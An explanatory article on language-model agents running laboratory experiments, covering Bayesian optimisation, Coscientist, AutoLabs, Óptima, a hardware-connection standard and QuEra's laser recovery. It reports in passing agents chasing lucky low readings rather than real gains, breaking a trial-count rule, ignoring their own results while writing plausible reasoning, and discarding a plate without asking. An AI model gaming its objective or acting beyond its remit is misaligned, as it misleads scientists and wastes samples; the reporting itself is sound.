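# Language-model agents in the laboratory: energy use, reliability and oversight

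## What it means for a language model to run an experiment

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that lets it take actions as well as write. In recent years chemists, biologists and materials scientists have begun connecting such agents to simulation programs, pipetting robots and measuring instruments. The agent reads a scientist's goal, chooses an experiment, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next one. Laboratories already had software that could do part of this job, and most of it was small and cheap to run. An agent therefore has to add enough beyond what the older software can do to justify the extra energy it uses and the mistakes it makes.

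### From text to action

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again for the next token. The text the model is given at each step is called its context, which includes the user's instructions, the exchange so far, and any documents or data that someone has added. A measurement taken this morning can affect what the model writes only if it is in the context.

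A language model on its own cannot look anything up or do any chemistry, as *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* points out. To make this possible, programmers add to its context a description of a few permitted actions and the format for requesting each one. When the model writes a request in that format, known as a tool call, ordinary software carries it out, for example by running a simulation or moving a robot arm, and adds the result to the context as text. The model then continues from there. An agent is a language model run in this loop, so that it can act, read the results and decide what to do next.

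Even when a language model runs an experiment, it only produces text. The software connecting the model to the laboratory determines what effect that text has there, and laboratories differ greatly in how much they allow.

### One experiment, step by step

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a very simple real case in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. They used a commercial pipetting robot and a plate reader (an instrument that measures how strongly liquids absorb light) on water and grocery-store food colouring.

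The task was to copy a colour. The team mixed a random recipe and measured its absorbance at three wavelengths. The agent then had to find volumes of red dye, yellow dye, blue dye and water, adding up to 250 microlitres, that gave the same three readings. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had two tools, one to run Python code that it wrote and one to submit a recipe. The instructions called the quantities x and y and never mentioned colour, so that the model could not use what it had learned about dyes.

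The agent's plan for each campaign (a series of experiments pursuing one stated objective) started with the same five recipes: equal parts of all four liquids, then each liquid alone. These are the centre and corners of the space of possible mixtures. The agent submitted each recipe as four numbers, which fixed control software turned into instrument commands. The robot picked up a fresh pipette tip, dispensed the liquids into a small well and mixed them by drawing the liquid up and down. The plate reader then measured three absorbances, which the software added to the agent's context. The physical part of each round took about four and a half minutes, and the agent's part took 19 seconds on average.

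A language model differs most from a fixed program in how it interprets results. In one campaign, the agent fitted a straight-line model to its first readings. The fit was poor because one of the absorbances had saturated, meaning that past a certain point, more dye hardly raised it. The agent tried smaller amounts and switched to curves that level off. When one of its Python programs crashed because a line was missing, the agent received the error message as text and corrected the code in its next tool call. It then searched the fitted curve for the recipe with the lowest predicted error and chose it next. Each campaign continued like this for 48 rounds, or about four hours, with nobody stepping in.

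Late in each campaign, the agent concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise, and it used many of its last wells to test near-identical recipes. This can lower the best recorded error by luck without improving the recipe. The objective was to get the lowest reading, and nobody had told the agent to distinguish lucky readings from real improvements.

Here, "running the experiment" meant little more than choosing recipes. People picked the problem, prepared the dyes and wrote the code that moved the robot arm. The agent could move the arm only through that code.

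### Narrow models and Bayesian optimisation

A self-driving laboratory is automated equipment joined to software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. At step $t$, the software has a history $h_t$ of past actions and observations. It picks an action $a_t$ from the set $A(h_t)$ of feasible experiments, and the laboratory returns an observation $o_t$, which may include a failure signal. Under this description, the software need not include a language model. A self-driving laboratory may also still need people. In *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, the journalist Sisson (2026) reports that when a rack jams at night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, a graduate student receives an alert and can log in remotely to try to fix it.

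Before language models, such laboratories usually chose experiments with a narrow model, meaning a model or algorithm built for one task, such as predicting a property of a molecule or proposing the next experiment from past data. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a catalyst mixed from ten ingredients. With only six possible amounts of each, there are about 60 million recipes. *Robustness under parameter and problem domain alterations of Bayesian optimization methods* notes that a single chemical reaction can take hours or days, so a chemist can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Even a method that can do nothing else is therefore useful if it gets the most out of a few dozen results.

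Bayesian optimisation is the best-known method of this kind. It fits a statistical model to past results and proposes the next experiment expected to be most useful. Suppose a chemist has run a reaction and got yields of 35% at 40 °C, 62% at 70 °C and 53% at 100 °C. The chemist now has to choose the next temperature, and the equipment can go up to 120 °C in steps of five degrees.

One of the method's two parts is a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a yield for each untested temperature, with an uncertainty, on the assumption that nearby temperatures give similar yields. This example assumes that yields vary around 50% (the average of the three) with a standard deviation of 15 points, that the correlation between two temperatures $d$ degrees apart is $e^{-d^2/800}$, and that the measurements have no noise. The uncertainty is then zero at the three tested temperatures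 and grows with distance from them.

The second part, the acquisition function, turns those predictions into a score. A common one is expected improvement: the average amount by which a trial would beat the best yield so far, with a worse result counting as zero. If the surrogate predicts a yield $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best so far is 62, the score is

$$EI = (\mu - 62)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - 62}{\sigma},$$

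where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Five of the candidates come out like this:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 48.7% | 5.3 points | 0.01 points |
| 75 °C | 63.3% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 80 °C | 62.8% | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 85 °C | 60.9% | 5.3 points | 1.6 points |
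| 120 °C | 48.9% | 11.7 points | 0.8 points |

The method picks 80 °C, although the predicted yield is highest at 75 °C. The prediction for 80 °C is half a point lower but less certain, so the actual yield has more room to exceed it. The rows for 55 °C and 120 °C show the same effect more clearly. Their predicted yields are almost equal, but 120 °C scores far higher because it is far from any temperature the chemist has tried. Specialists call this balancing exploitation (testing where results already look good) against exploration (testing where little is known). The chemist runs the reaction at 80 °C and adds the fourth yield to the data, and the method repeats the calculation.

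Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the method to work by Harold Kushner in 1964 and writes that it works best with typically no more than about 20 adjustable quantities and at most a few hundred trials. Natural scientists took it up in earnest only in the mid-2010s, according to Yu and colleagues. *Efficient Closed-loop Maximization of Carbon Nanotube Growth Rate using Bayesian Optimization* describes a typical use, in which the method chose the temperature and three gas settings for growing nanotubes. Yu and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random choice on a catalyst problem, giving each 200 simulated trials that used a model fitted to existing data in place of laboratory experiments. The best catalyst found by random choice wasted 245 millivolts, compared with 219 for the best found by Bayesian optimisation.

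An obvious weakness of the method is that it uses no chemical knowledge unless a person supplies it. The surrogate in the temperature example contains only three yields and an assumption about smoothness, so if the solvent boils at 100 °C, a person has to add that fact. *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind* reports that the developers of a well-known mobile robot chemist noted the same limitation in its search for catalysts by Bayesian optimisation, which drew on no existing chemical knowledge.

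### Adam and Coscientist

One early approach was to write the knowledge in by hand. Adam, a robot scientist that a team at Aberystwyth University in Wales commissioned at the end of 2005, studied yeast. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to find the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which yeast is known to have but which nobody had matched to a gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps. The software looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated each match as a hypothesis. It then used the metabolic model to work out which nutrients should change the growth of a yeast strain lacking that gene. The robot grew the strains with and without those nutrients, and statistical software compared the growth curves.

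Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of them. The team verified three conclusions by hand and found evidence for six more in the literature. Adam went wrong on one gene. Its growth data fitted the idea that the gene encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, but the gene is also involved in regulating metabolism, which could explain the same data. The metabolic model did not represent that kind of regulation, so the software could not include this explanation among its hypotheses. People had built that model, and the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* credits two of its researchers with helping to construct it and with designing the basic format of the experiments. This preparation gave the team a complete formal account of the reasoning, which *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper on Adam, describes as a record of more than 10,000 linked units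 of research, ten levels deep.

Coscientist got its chemical knowledge from a language model and the internet instead. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, 2023) built it around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and gave it four commands: search the web, run Python code, search technical documentation, and carry out an experiment. It wrote the robot's instructions itself, unlike the agent in the dye experiment.

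In the main demonstration, the researchers gave Coscientist a pipetting robot, a plate of stock solutions and a request for two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Coscientist searched the web for typical conditions, chose suitable reagents from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote the program. The program used the wrong command name for the robot's heater-shaker, a device released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the manual and rewrote the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis found the expected product in both mixtures. The result is modest, because both are textbook reactions and the task did not require a good yield.

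The work was not fully autonomous, since people moved the plates between instruments by hand. In a separate test, Coscientist had to identify three coloured liquids from their light absorption, and it succeeded only after a prompt to think about how different colours absorb light. When it sent a job to a remote commercial laboratory, the code worked, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a sign that such laboratories need automatic quality checks.

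### What agents might add, and what they might cost

Developers of newer systems expect agents to take over work for which self-driving laboratories still need specialists. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, argue that Bayesian optimisation remains hard for many scientists to use because someone has to turn the goal into a well-posed problem, write the code that links the optimiser to the equipment, and interpret the results. An agent could take the goal in plain language and write the procedure. It could also connect instruments that were not designed to work together by reading their documentation and writing the necessary code. If a measurement started to drift or a reagent ran out, an agent could try to work out the cause, whereas a fixed program would stop or, worse, continue. Agents could also save time. Möller and colleagues cite a catalyst campaign in which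 people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent spent about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast.

In the same campaign, the agent made reasoning errors that gave no outward sign, and only human inspection caught them. Möller and colleagues also acknowledge "substantial inference costs" for their system, where inference means running a trained model. Anyone can reproduce the temperature table above with a calculator, but an agent making the same choice runs a very large model once for every token it writes. In the dye experiment, the context also grew with each of the 48 rounds.

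How much energy does an agent use for each useful result, and how much of that energy goes to something a narrow model could not have supplied? Once a model's text can operate equipment, how often will the model do the wrong thing, and will anything stop it before it ruins a sample, damages an instrument or records a false finding?

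## Connecting the agent to simulations and instruments

A robot cannot act on a sentence such as "make me eight calibration samples". A person or a program must work out the individual steps, assign a numerical value to each, and convert the result into a form the machine accepts. A driver, which is software that translates commands into the signals a particular instrument responds to, does the final conversion. Laboratories differ in how much of the earlier work they give to a language model, and in whether the model keeps working after the experiment starts.

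### From a request to robot instructions

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, has a robot called Big Kahuna that mixes, heats, stirs and filters chemicals in trays of vials. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist who knows the chemistry and an engineer who knows the robot usually program it by refining the steps together, which can take weeks. Gihan Panapitiya and colleagues at PNNL built AutoLabs, a system of several agents, to translate the scientist's experiment into steps for the robot.

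One test request in *AutoLabs* (2025) is for eight 10-millilitre samples of naphthalene in methanol, each containing between 5 and 50 milligrams of naphthalene. The robot has to cap the vials and shake them for ten minutes. A supervisor agent divides the work among five other agents. One asks the user about anything unclear. The others calculate the amounts, decide which chemical goes in which vial, add any heating, stirring and waiting, and put the procedure in order. The result is a strictly formatted list with one action per line, such as adding 5 milligrams of naphthalene powder to a particular vial. Another agent checks the list, and the user then chooses hardware options such as pipette tip size, with suggestions from the system.

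Ordinary code, rather than the language model, writes the robot's file by converting the list into the format Big Kahuna reads. Panapitiya and colleagues found that fixed rules did this without errors, whereas a language model can make mistakes and uses many tokens on such long files. The code still queries a language model for some facts, such as a chemical's density.

To find out which parts of AutoLabs mattered, the team ran 20 versions of it on five requests, ten times each. Nobody helped. Whenever the system asked a question, software replied that it should use its best judgment. The team then compared each procedure with a correct one that they had written by hand, using two measures. The F1 score covers the steps. If $P$ is the share of generated steps that belong in the correct procedure, and $R$ is the share of correct steps that the system included, then

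$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and a perfect score is 1. The other measure covers the amounts. If $x_i$ is the amount of a chemical that the procedure puts in a vial, $y_i$ is the correct amount, and there are $N$ such pairs, then

$$\text{nRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}}{\max y - \min y}.$$

In a procedure whose correct amounts run from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, an nRMSE of 0.03 means a typical error of 30 microlitres.

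The choice of language model made the biggest difference. The team used two OpenAI models that are now well out of date: GPT-4o, and o3-mini, which reasons through a problem before answering. In the multi-agent versions, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini throughout cut the error in amounts by 83%. In the single-agent versions, it cut the error by 75% but raised the average F1 score only from 0.785 to 0.814. GPT-4o often identified the necessary steps but got the quantities wrong. In one request, ethylene carbonate came as a 1% solution, and GPT-4o treated it as the pure chemical.

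Other components had mixed effects. A checklist of common mistakes improved the steps. An open-ended review of the whole procedure improved the amounts, cutting the error by 37% in the single-agent GPT-4o version and by more than half in the others. That review always used o3-mini, so the gain may come from the better model rather than from the checking. Calculation tools helped with two requests but hurt with another, in which the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" and got the wrong concentration. The multi-agent version that used o3-mini throughout, with the tools and the checklist, had the lowest error in amounts, at 0.03. The same version with a single agent had the highest F1 score, at 0.87, so dividing the work among agents did not improve every measure.

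These scores compare one written procedure with another, so a good score does not show that the robot made the right samples. The detailed results include errors, although Panapitiya told PNNL's press office that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully in every instance. When an engineer who knew Big Kahuna well worked through the five requests with the system, the calibration samples went perfectly, but some of the other procedures lacked stirring commands, and the engineer did not notice all the omissions. In the hardest request, AutoLabs inserted a delay that made the reaction timers useless until the engineer asked for its removal.

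AutoLabs finishes its work before the robot starts. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of agents built on its Gemini models, similarly prepared recipes for a furnace. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react at high temperature and leave a thin solid film. Co-Scientist adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's constraints in minutes, and the team used them to grow single-layer films of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide) at the first attempt. Co-Scientist also designed a safe route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered solid that resembled the intended one, but the team has yet to confirm its atomic structure.

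The abstract describes the reactor as semi-automated, so people presumably did part of the work, but it does not list their steps or compare the recipes with standard ones. Success at the first attempt is useful to a laboratory, but it is weak evidence that the model added anything a published recipe would not have supplied.

### Reasoning at every step, or writing a program

A campaign needs a new decision after each result, so a single handover is not enough. In the dye experiment, the language model made each decision. An agent that works this way can respond to anything unusual in a reading. But it has to produce text even when the next action is routine, its context grows with every round, and it may handle two identical situations differently.

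Alternatively, the agent can write a program that repeats the loop without it. The program gets the next experiment from an optimiser, sends the settings to the instrument, waits for the result and records it. It runs the same way every time, and people can read it beforehand. It also saves the energy of running a large model for each routine action. But a program can handle only the situations its author anticipated, so it needs a way to call the agent back when something requires judgement.

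Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, chose a design between the two. Their system, k-agents, calibrates a superconducting quantum processor. One agent splits a written procedure into stages, each with one experiment and a plain-language rule for what should follow. The system generates code to run the experiment. Another agent examines the resulting plot and writes a short report, which the first agent uses with the rule to pick the next stage. The first agent needs only the current stage to make this choice, so its context stays short even in a long procedure. The agents worked for hours without help and produced entangled quantum states about as well as human experts. Beforehand, people had written code for each type of experiment, documented its settings and supplied instructions and example plots to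 show how to read the results.

### La Agente Óptima

Möller and colleagues' system, Óptima, gives more of the work to a program. A scientist describes the goal to a coordinating agent, which interprets the request and, later, the results. It delegates the coding to a specialist agent, a language model with its own instructions and context. The specialist reads the technical documentation, writes a campaign program in Python with instructions for running it, tests both and saves them in a shared folder. Using a separate agent keeps pages of documentation and error messages out of the coordinating agent's context. The specialist also keeps notes on what worked, for use in later campaigns.

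A separate service called BO-MCP does the Bayesian optimisation. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). The service stores the results and returns each suggestion with the predicted result and its uncertainty. The agents connect to it through MCP, the campaign program uses ordinary web requests, and both work on the same stored record. The campaign's history therefore survives if the program crashes, and the agents do not have to keep it in their contexts.

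The coordinating agent starts the program as a background task. A monitor reads everything the program prints and sends the agent a message only for important events, such as a completed experiment or an error. The message is added to the agent's current work if it is busy and wakes it if it is idle. In a five-day campaign on a flow-chemistry robot, which pumps reagents through narrow tubes under bright light, the robot was in use for 34 hours, while Óptima's language models and tools ran for only 2 hours and 16 minutes.

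The arrangement depends on the program checking for the right things. In a campaign on droplets, the specialist had written its program to record every failed measurement as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. The camera failed on a promising group of mixtures, so the optimiser avoided them. The coordinating agent found the mistake only when it reviewed the results.

#### How a goal becomes a quantum-chemistry calculation

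For simulations, Óptima uses PySCF, a software package that calculates how electrons behave in a molecule. Möller and colleagues tested this route on phosphines, molecules in which a phosphorus atom carries three chemical groups. Chemists attach phosphines to metal catalysts to adjust how the catalysts behave. The operator supplied a list of 12 possible groups. Since the order of the three does not matter and a group may appear more than once, the number of candidates is

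$$\binom{12+3-1}{3} = 364.$$

The operator also set four aims: two electronic properties close to target values, a small volume and few atoms. One of the electronic properties, with a target of −5.8 electronvolts, was the energy of the highest occupied orbital, which indicates how readily a molecule gives up electrons. The operator fixed the calculation method and the number of calculations too.

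The specialist built a table of the 364 molecules and wrote the campaign program. It tested the program first with invented results and then with one real calculation on the simplest phosphine, PH₃. Óptima chose eight varied molecules to start with, and BO-MCP then suggested two at a time. The program sent each molecule to PySCF as a short text code. A fixed sequence of steps ran the calculation with the same settings every time and kept the bulky intermediate data in the computer's memory, so none of it entered a language model's context. The program received a few numbers, calculated how far each was from its target, and submitted the differences to BO-MCP. The loop still used an older language model, GPT-4.1, to pick the type of analysis after each calculation.

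After 28 calculations, the operator asked how far to continue. Óptima recommended ten more because the gains were levelling off, but the operator ordered 20. All 48 calculations ran successfully. No molecule met both electronic targets, because the groups that improved one property worsened the other. The final 20 calculations improved a combined measure of the four aims by only about 7%, so Óptima's advice was reasonable.

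Such a program optimises whatever the simulation returns, which may differ from what a real molecule would do. In another campaign, on light-emitting molecules, the team chose molecules whose properties were already published and hid the published values from the agent. Óptima's calculations, which needed little computing power, ranked the molecules well but did not reproduce the unusual energy gap that makes them interesting.

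#### Moving from simulations to a robot

The flow-chemistry robot needed more translation and more human help. The operator supplied tables of the available chemicals, their concentrations and the permitted range of each setting. For each experiment, Óptima replaced the chemical names with the robot's own codes, converted the reaction time to the right units and added the fixed settings for the measurement. The operator's table said the lamp could run at any brightness from 0 to 100%, but Óptima queried the robot's software, found that the lamp had only five settings, and limited the search to those. Before the robot did anything, Óptima showed the operator a sample request to check.

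The operator sent 69 messages over the five days, including a decision to drop one of the two original objectives and a request to investigate a yield of exactly zero. People also prepared the hardware, and a technician had to confirm that the right vials were in the right places.

#### What the architecture comparisons found

Möller and colleagues compared Óptima's design with three simpler ones. All the agents used GPT-5.4, and the researchers tested them on two problems that needed no laboratory. The first was a six-input version of the Ackley function, a mathematical formula with one best point and many misleading peaks. The second was a table of 1,728 real reactions with measured yields. The agents could look up one reaction at a time but could not see the table. The researchers ran each design three times per problem, with 60 trials per run.

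| Design | Average final Ackley score (best is 1) | Runs that found a yield of at least 90% | Average trials needed to find it | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist writes the program (Óptima) | 0.770 | 3 of 3 | 25 | 2.72 million |
| The main agent writes the program | 0.557 | 3 of 3 | 38 | 1.24 million |
| The main agent calls the optimiser at every step | 0.319 | 3 of 3 | 45 | 2.41 million |
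| The main agent writes its own optimiser | 0.411 | 1 of 3 | 26 (one run) | 0.18 million |

The two middle rows give the closest comparison between writing a program and reasoning step by step, because in both a single agent used BO-MCP. The agent that wrote a program did better on both problems and used about half as many tokens.

The saving in tokens is easy to explain, but the better results are harder to explain. Möller and colleagues point to the burden of copying every suggestion and result by hand, but an optimiser with the same settings and data makes equally good suggestions whether a program or an agent delivers the data. The agents chose their own settings, and the team did not fix the random element in the search, so the difference could come from the settings, copying errors or luck. Three runs are too few to tell which. The team treats the comparison as evidence about whole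 workflows, not single components.

The specialist agent more than doubled the number of tokens used. It helped a good deal on the Ackley function and much less on the reactions, where all six runs of the two program-writing designs ended at a yield of 99.8% or higher. Möller and colleagues argue that its main benefit comes in long campaigns, where a single context would fill up with technical detail, but a test of 60 quick trials cannot show that benefit. A laboratory with a short, simple search could reasonably start with one agent that writes a program for an existing optimiser.

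The team also tried eight language models in the specialist's role, with six runs each. Of the 48 runs, 40 followed all the rules. Of the other eight runs, seven broke the rule that a run must use exactly 60 trials, including those spent on testing and debugging. In a real laboratory, a program that miscounts its trials could use up samples that somebody needs. GPT-5.4 followed the rules in all six of its runs, but the team had developed Óptima with that model and written the instructions in response to its early mistakes.

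### The Model Hardware Standard

Óptima's developers had to connect each machine differently. The droplet instrument exchanged messages through a shared channel, and the flow-chemistry robot had its own password-protected web service. Such custom work is common because most laboratory instruments come with their own software and cannot communicate with each other. In August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. The standard is meant to give every device the same kind of connection, and an agent built on any company's language model can use it. It grew out of work with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia.

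The central part is a driver with a few basic commands. A "read" command gets a value from the device, such as its temperature, and a "write" command changes a setting. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so that agents and other devices can find it.

An agent needs to know more about a device than its commands. The weight of a robot arm, for instance, affects how to move it safely, but may be recorded only in a paper manual or remembered by a technician. The user adds such facts to the driver in plain language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file before it uses the device.

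The agent can then control the device by making tool calls through MCP, typing commands at the command line, or writing code files that chain together commands for one or more devices. Code files let the agent hand control to a program, which suits long tasks and anything that has to happen faster than a language model can respond. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had worked out what each adjustment did. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, without further reasoning from Claude.

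Anthropic's main claim is that the standard cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Early users' reports are somewhat less dramatic but also suggest that it saves time. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the launch by the IT company noze, describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that connected a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader in about eight hours. A doctoral student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week. The companies and laboratories that reported such times had all chosen to take part in the preview, and none ran a controlled comparison.

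The standard competes with SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory instruments that has existed since 2018. In noze's view, the new element is a device description that a language model can read and that includes physical constraints and safety limits. Two days after the launch, noze could find no public specification, so outsiders could not check how well the limits work. Anthropic also acknowledges that the standard does not yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface. A determined team can sometimes get around this, as with the Carnegie Mellon plate reader, which had only an on-screen control panel.

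At Carnegie Mellon, the agent measured how a sample responded to different doses and found that the highest doses had saturated the reading. It discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the experiment again without asking anyone. A fixed script could have done this only if its author had foreseen the problem. Noze is therefore not quite right that the agent in all the published trials produced a fixed script and had no further role.

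### QuEra's laser

The best-documented use of the standard is at QuEra, which builds quantum computers out of individual atoms. Lasers control the atoms, and each laser has to hold an extremely precise frequency. A bump or a change in temperature can knock a laser off its frequency, which stops the machine. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that recovery is difficult because the laser can settle at a stable but wrong frequency and appear to have recovered. Someone has to push a coarse control far enough to free the laser, bring it back with finer controls, and check the result against an independent measurement of wavelength. This takes an expert five to ten minutes, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night.

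Four QuEra specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery program, but it handled only the faults they had anticipated. The company then gave Claude the problem and access, through the standard, to a test system worth about $700,000. Claude proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the measurements and revised the method, often overnight. According to noze, four separate copies of Claude shared the job: one suggested an improvement, one wrote the code, one ran it and one studied the log. They turned the old fixed sequence into a decision tree. If the frequency has barely moved, for example, the program adjusts only one or two controls.

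The finished program runs without any AI. It reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and carries out the matching recovery. It reports success only if the laser is stable and the wavelength is correct. QuEra tested it on seven types of disturbance, 100 times each, without giving it the type. The program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. The easier cases took between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14. All five failures came from the same problem with the test equipment, and the program correctly reported each one as a failure.

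The 99.3% success rate is usually compared with 58% for the earlier, hand-written program. QuEra's article and press release both give the 700 trials, but neither gives the 58%. That figure comes from noze, which adds that each attempt took about 150 seconds. Noze also says the specialists worked for several months, while QuEra says two to three weeks, and it does not describe the faults on which the old program scored 58%. The 99.3% is therefore well supported, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

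The engineers also chose the test faults and caused them deliberately. During the project, the laser lost its frequency on its own 43 times in a busy laboratory and recovered automatically every time, which is better evidence that the program can cope with ordinary conditions. All of this happened on one test system, and QuEra has not yet installed the program in its working machines.

People did much of the work. QuEra (2026) says in its press release that its engineers defined the task, checked the work at each stage and chose the criteria for success. More than once, a laser specialist stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. The agent could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment, according to noze, and it often paused for permission before even slightly risky actions, which left some experiments idle overnight.

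QuEra also had Claude tune the laser by finding the best values for 12 settings that affect one another. After about 12,500 trials, the agent had cut the noise in the laser's frequency to a fifth of its previous level. The laser then held its frequency for 19 hours, whereas before tuning it had lost it 1.6 times an hour. On an instrument the agent had not used for tuning, the agent's settings matched a specialist's across most of the range and removed a source of noise the specialist had missed. The tuning procedure still needs the agent each time it runs, but QuEra's engineers plan to turn it into a standalone program as well.

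## Choosing the next experiment with a language model, an optimiser or both

Once an agent can operate the equipment, something still has to choose each experiment. In Óptima, the agent sets up the search and a Bayesian optimiser chooses each experiment. In the dye experiment, the language model chose every recipe. The two methods use different information, and tests comparing them have given conflicting results.

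### How an optimiser ranks experiments

Bayesian optimisation runs whichever experiment scores highest on its acquisition function. In the earlier temperature example, the best yield so far was 62%, and the surrogate predicted 62.8% at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. To get the expected improvement, the method divides the predicted gain by the uncertainty, which gives $z = 0.8/4.5 \approx 0.18$. For that value, $\Phi(z)$ is about 0.57 and $\varphi(z)$ is about 0.39, so

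$$EI \approx 0.8 \times 0.57 + 4.5 \times 0.39 \approx 0.46 + 1.76 \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

Almost four-fifths of the score comes from the second term, which reflects the uncertainty.

Another common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, is simpler. It adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

$$UCB = \mu + \kappa\sigma.$$

The user chooses $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1, 80 °C again scores highest of the five temperatures in the earlier table, at 67.3. If $\kappa$ is 2, 120 °C scores highest at 72.3, just ahead of 80 °C at 71.8. The yields and the surrogate are the same in both cases. Someone who uses an optimiser is therefore still deciding how much to explore, even if they only accept the software's default.

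An optimiser takes every past result into account when it chooses an experiment, and anyone can check its arithmetic. It is much worse at recognising that several ingredients are of the same kind. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier robot campaign at the University of Liverpool in which Bayesian optimisation could add any of three dyes to a catalyst mixture. All three made the catalyst worse. Because the method treated the dyes as unrelated ingredients, it had to learn this separately for each one, and would have had to do the same for a hundred dyes.

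### How a language model chooses

A language model can avoid that problem because it was trained on text about dyes. Its choice depends partly on what it learned in training and partly on the results in its context. It calculates an acquisition function only if it writes code to do so.

One way to combine the two methods is to use a language model as the optimiser's surrogate, as Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) did in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*. The model read descriptions of how chemists had made and tested earlier materials, then predicted the result for a new one, with an uncertainty estimate. On benchmarks it matched or beat a Gaussian process. In laboratory experiments on turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, the method found catalysts that came close to the maximum yield that thermodynamics allows, in six rounds with a pool of 3,700 candidates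 and in ten rounds with a pool of 360,000.

When a language model chooses experiments directly, it is hard to tell why it chose them. An agent can write a convincing paragraph about the latest results and then propose the same experiment it would have proposed without them. If so, the laboratory is spending money on a feedback loop that doesn't affect which experiments are chosen.

### The shuffled-results test

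Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this directly by giving an agent false results. They used BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a language model chooses which genes to disable in human cells. The aim is to find "hits", genes whose loss strongly changes a measured response, such as the production of an immune signalling protein. The researchers had five existing datasets, each covering more than 18,000 genes, so they could look up the outcome of any choice. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results before the next round. It had no other tools.

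In the shuffled version, the agent saw real measurements attached to the wrong genes. The overall spread of the numbers stayed the same, but they no longer contained any information about which genes to try next. An agent that was learning from its results should have found fewer hits. Averaged over the five datasets, the agents did as follows:

| Language model | Hits with real results | Hits with shuffled results |
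|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 28 | 30 |

Giving the models false results did not reduce the number of hits they found. The small gains in the right-hand column probably mean nothing, but a model that was using the real results should have found clearly fewer hits with false ones. A random selection of 640 genes would contain about 31 hits, so Qwen did no better than chance even with the real results. Claude's choices clearly reflected useful knowledge about genes, but five rounds of measurements did not improve them. Gupta and colleagues report the same pattern on three datasets of molecular properties.

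The researchers also tested whether the small models lacked the necessary knowledge. They took the long list of numbers that each model uses internally to represent a gene, and gave these lists to two standard optimisers. One optimiser, which fits a linear model and chooses by upper confidence bound, found an average of 45 hits with Llama's numbers and 54 with Qwen's. The models contained enough information to do better, but did not combine it with the experimental results.

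Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that classical methods consistently beat the agents is too strong for the gene data. Claude averaged 53 hits, about level with the better of the linear optimiser's two scores. The other optimiser, a Gaussian process, averaged 50, but only because it found 148 hits in one dataset. In the other four it found between 22 and 30, which is no better than chance.

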